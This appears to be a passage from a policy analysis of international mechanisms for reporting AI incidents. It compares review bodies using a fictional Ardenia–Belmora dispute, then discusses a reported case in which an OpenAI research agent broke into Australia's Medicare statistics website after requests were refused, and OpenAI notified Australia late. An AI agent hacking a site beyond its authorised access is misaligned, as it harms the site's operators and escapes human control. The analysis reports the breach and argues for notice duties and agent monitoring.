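| 75 | Experts visit Ardenia | | |
| 84 | | | Last day for Ardenia to send a full notice and correct its procedure |
| 85 | | | If Ardenia has not done so, members stop accepting its test results |
| 115 | | The judges start work | |
| 165 | Publishes its recommendations | | |
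| 295 | | The judges issue their ruling | |
| 475 | | Members adopt the ruling after an appeal | |
| 713 | Asks Ardenia what has changed | | |
| 931 | | Ardenia's time to comply ends | |
| 1,081 | | Arbitrators set the penalty | |

Suppose first that Ardenia is small and has one laboratory, which sells mostly abroad. Ardenia gains little by staying silent, so the recommending panel would probably succeed. The panel can ask for a specific change by a set date, such as letting one official send notices without asking ministers, and the AI office would welcome the request. But other hospitals might wait more than five months for a warning.

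If Ardenia were a small country, the tribunal would probably never reach a ruling against it, because its government would settle during the consultations to avoid legal costs and the risk of a penalty. It might pay for the hospital's repairs, which could satisfy Belmora but leave the faulty procedure in place. If the fact-finding body reviewed the case instead, Ardenia would most likely hand over its records by day 13 and correct the procedure well before day 84.

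If Ardenia is powerful and Belmora's hospitals depend on its models, Ardenia might refuse to receive the recommending panel's experts, who would then publish a report based on Belmora's evidence. Opposition politicians in Ardenia could use the report, but the government could ignore it with few consequences.

Belmora might not dare to take a powerful Ardenia to the tribunal. If it did, Ardenia could dispute the meaning of "serious", claim a national security exception and use every stage of the procedure. The first penalty would come almost three years after the break-in, and it would be trivial if the rules limited it to Belmora's loss. Even if the members halved every time limit, the penalty would take about eighteen months.

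If Ardenia were powerful, it could also refuse to give the fact-finding body any records, and the reviewers could not prove when the laboratory's alarm went off. But Ardenia certainly knew about the break-in by day 10, when it received Belmora's letter. If it had still sent no notice by day 13, it would be in breach whatever its records contained. The hospital's logs would supply most of the other evidence.

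Members are less certain to carry out the agreed response. Some would fear losing access to Ardenian models and might keep accepting Ardenia's tests, and Ardenia could retaliate against those that stopped. It might also send the missing notice to end the embarrassment without changing its procedure. Even so, the reviewers would have warned hospitals everywhere by day 17, without needing Ardenia's cooperation.

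These outcomes are guesses based on how states have behaved in other fields. The case also suits the fact-finding body, because anyone can check whether a notice arrived. If the dispute were about whether a laboratory had tested a model thoroughly enough, the reviewers would need evidence from inside the laboratory and could not finish in thirty days. The recommending panel's visit and the tribunal's legal procedure would then be more useful.

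### The Medicare breach

In the real Australian case, the longest delay came before anyone outside OpenAI knew. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research spending on medicine broke into the Medicare statistics website early on 19 June, Australian time, after the site refused some of its requests. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names but apparently no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

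Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, with dates set out by Information Age, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. They took the website offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

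The email came 83 days after the breach. In the invented case, the fact-finding body would have finished by about then. With a 72-hour limit running from the breach, notice would have been due on 22 June, when OpenAI apparently did not yet know what its agent had done. If the limit ran from 12 August, notice would have been due on 15 August, and the email was 26 days late. The later start is fairer, but it rewards a company that does not look for incidents. A 72-hour promise therefore needs a separate duty to monitor agents during tests.

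OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and in November it alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is only one case, but a laboratory that monitors its agents this way could meet a 72-hour limit.

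OpenAI, not the United States, failed to report the Medicare breach promptly. The United States had not promised to tell Australia about such incidents, so even a powerful review body could not have found that it broke a commitment. If it had promised to make its laboratories report them, reviewers could have asked whether American law required OpenAI to do so and what officials did when the company was late.

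Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has told the inquiry that it would welcome such a law. Government agencies may need reporting deadlines too. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, Services Australia notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches, and it had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.
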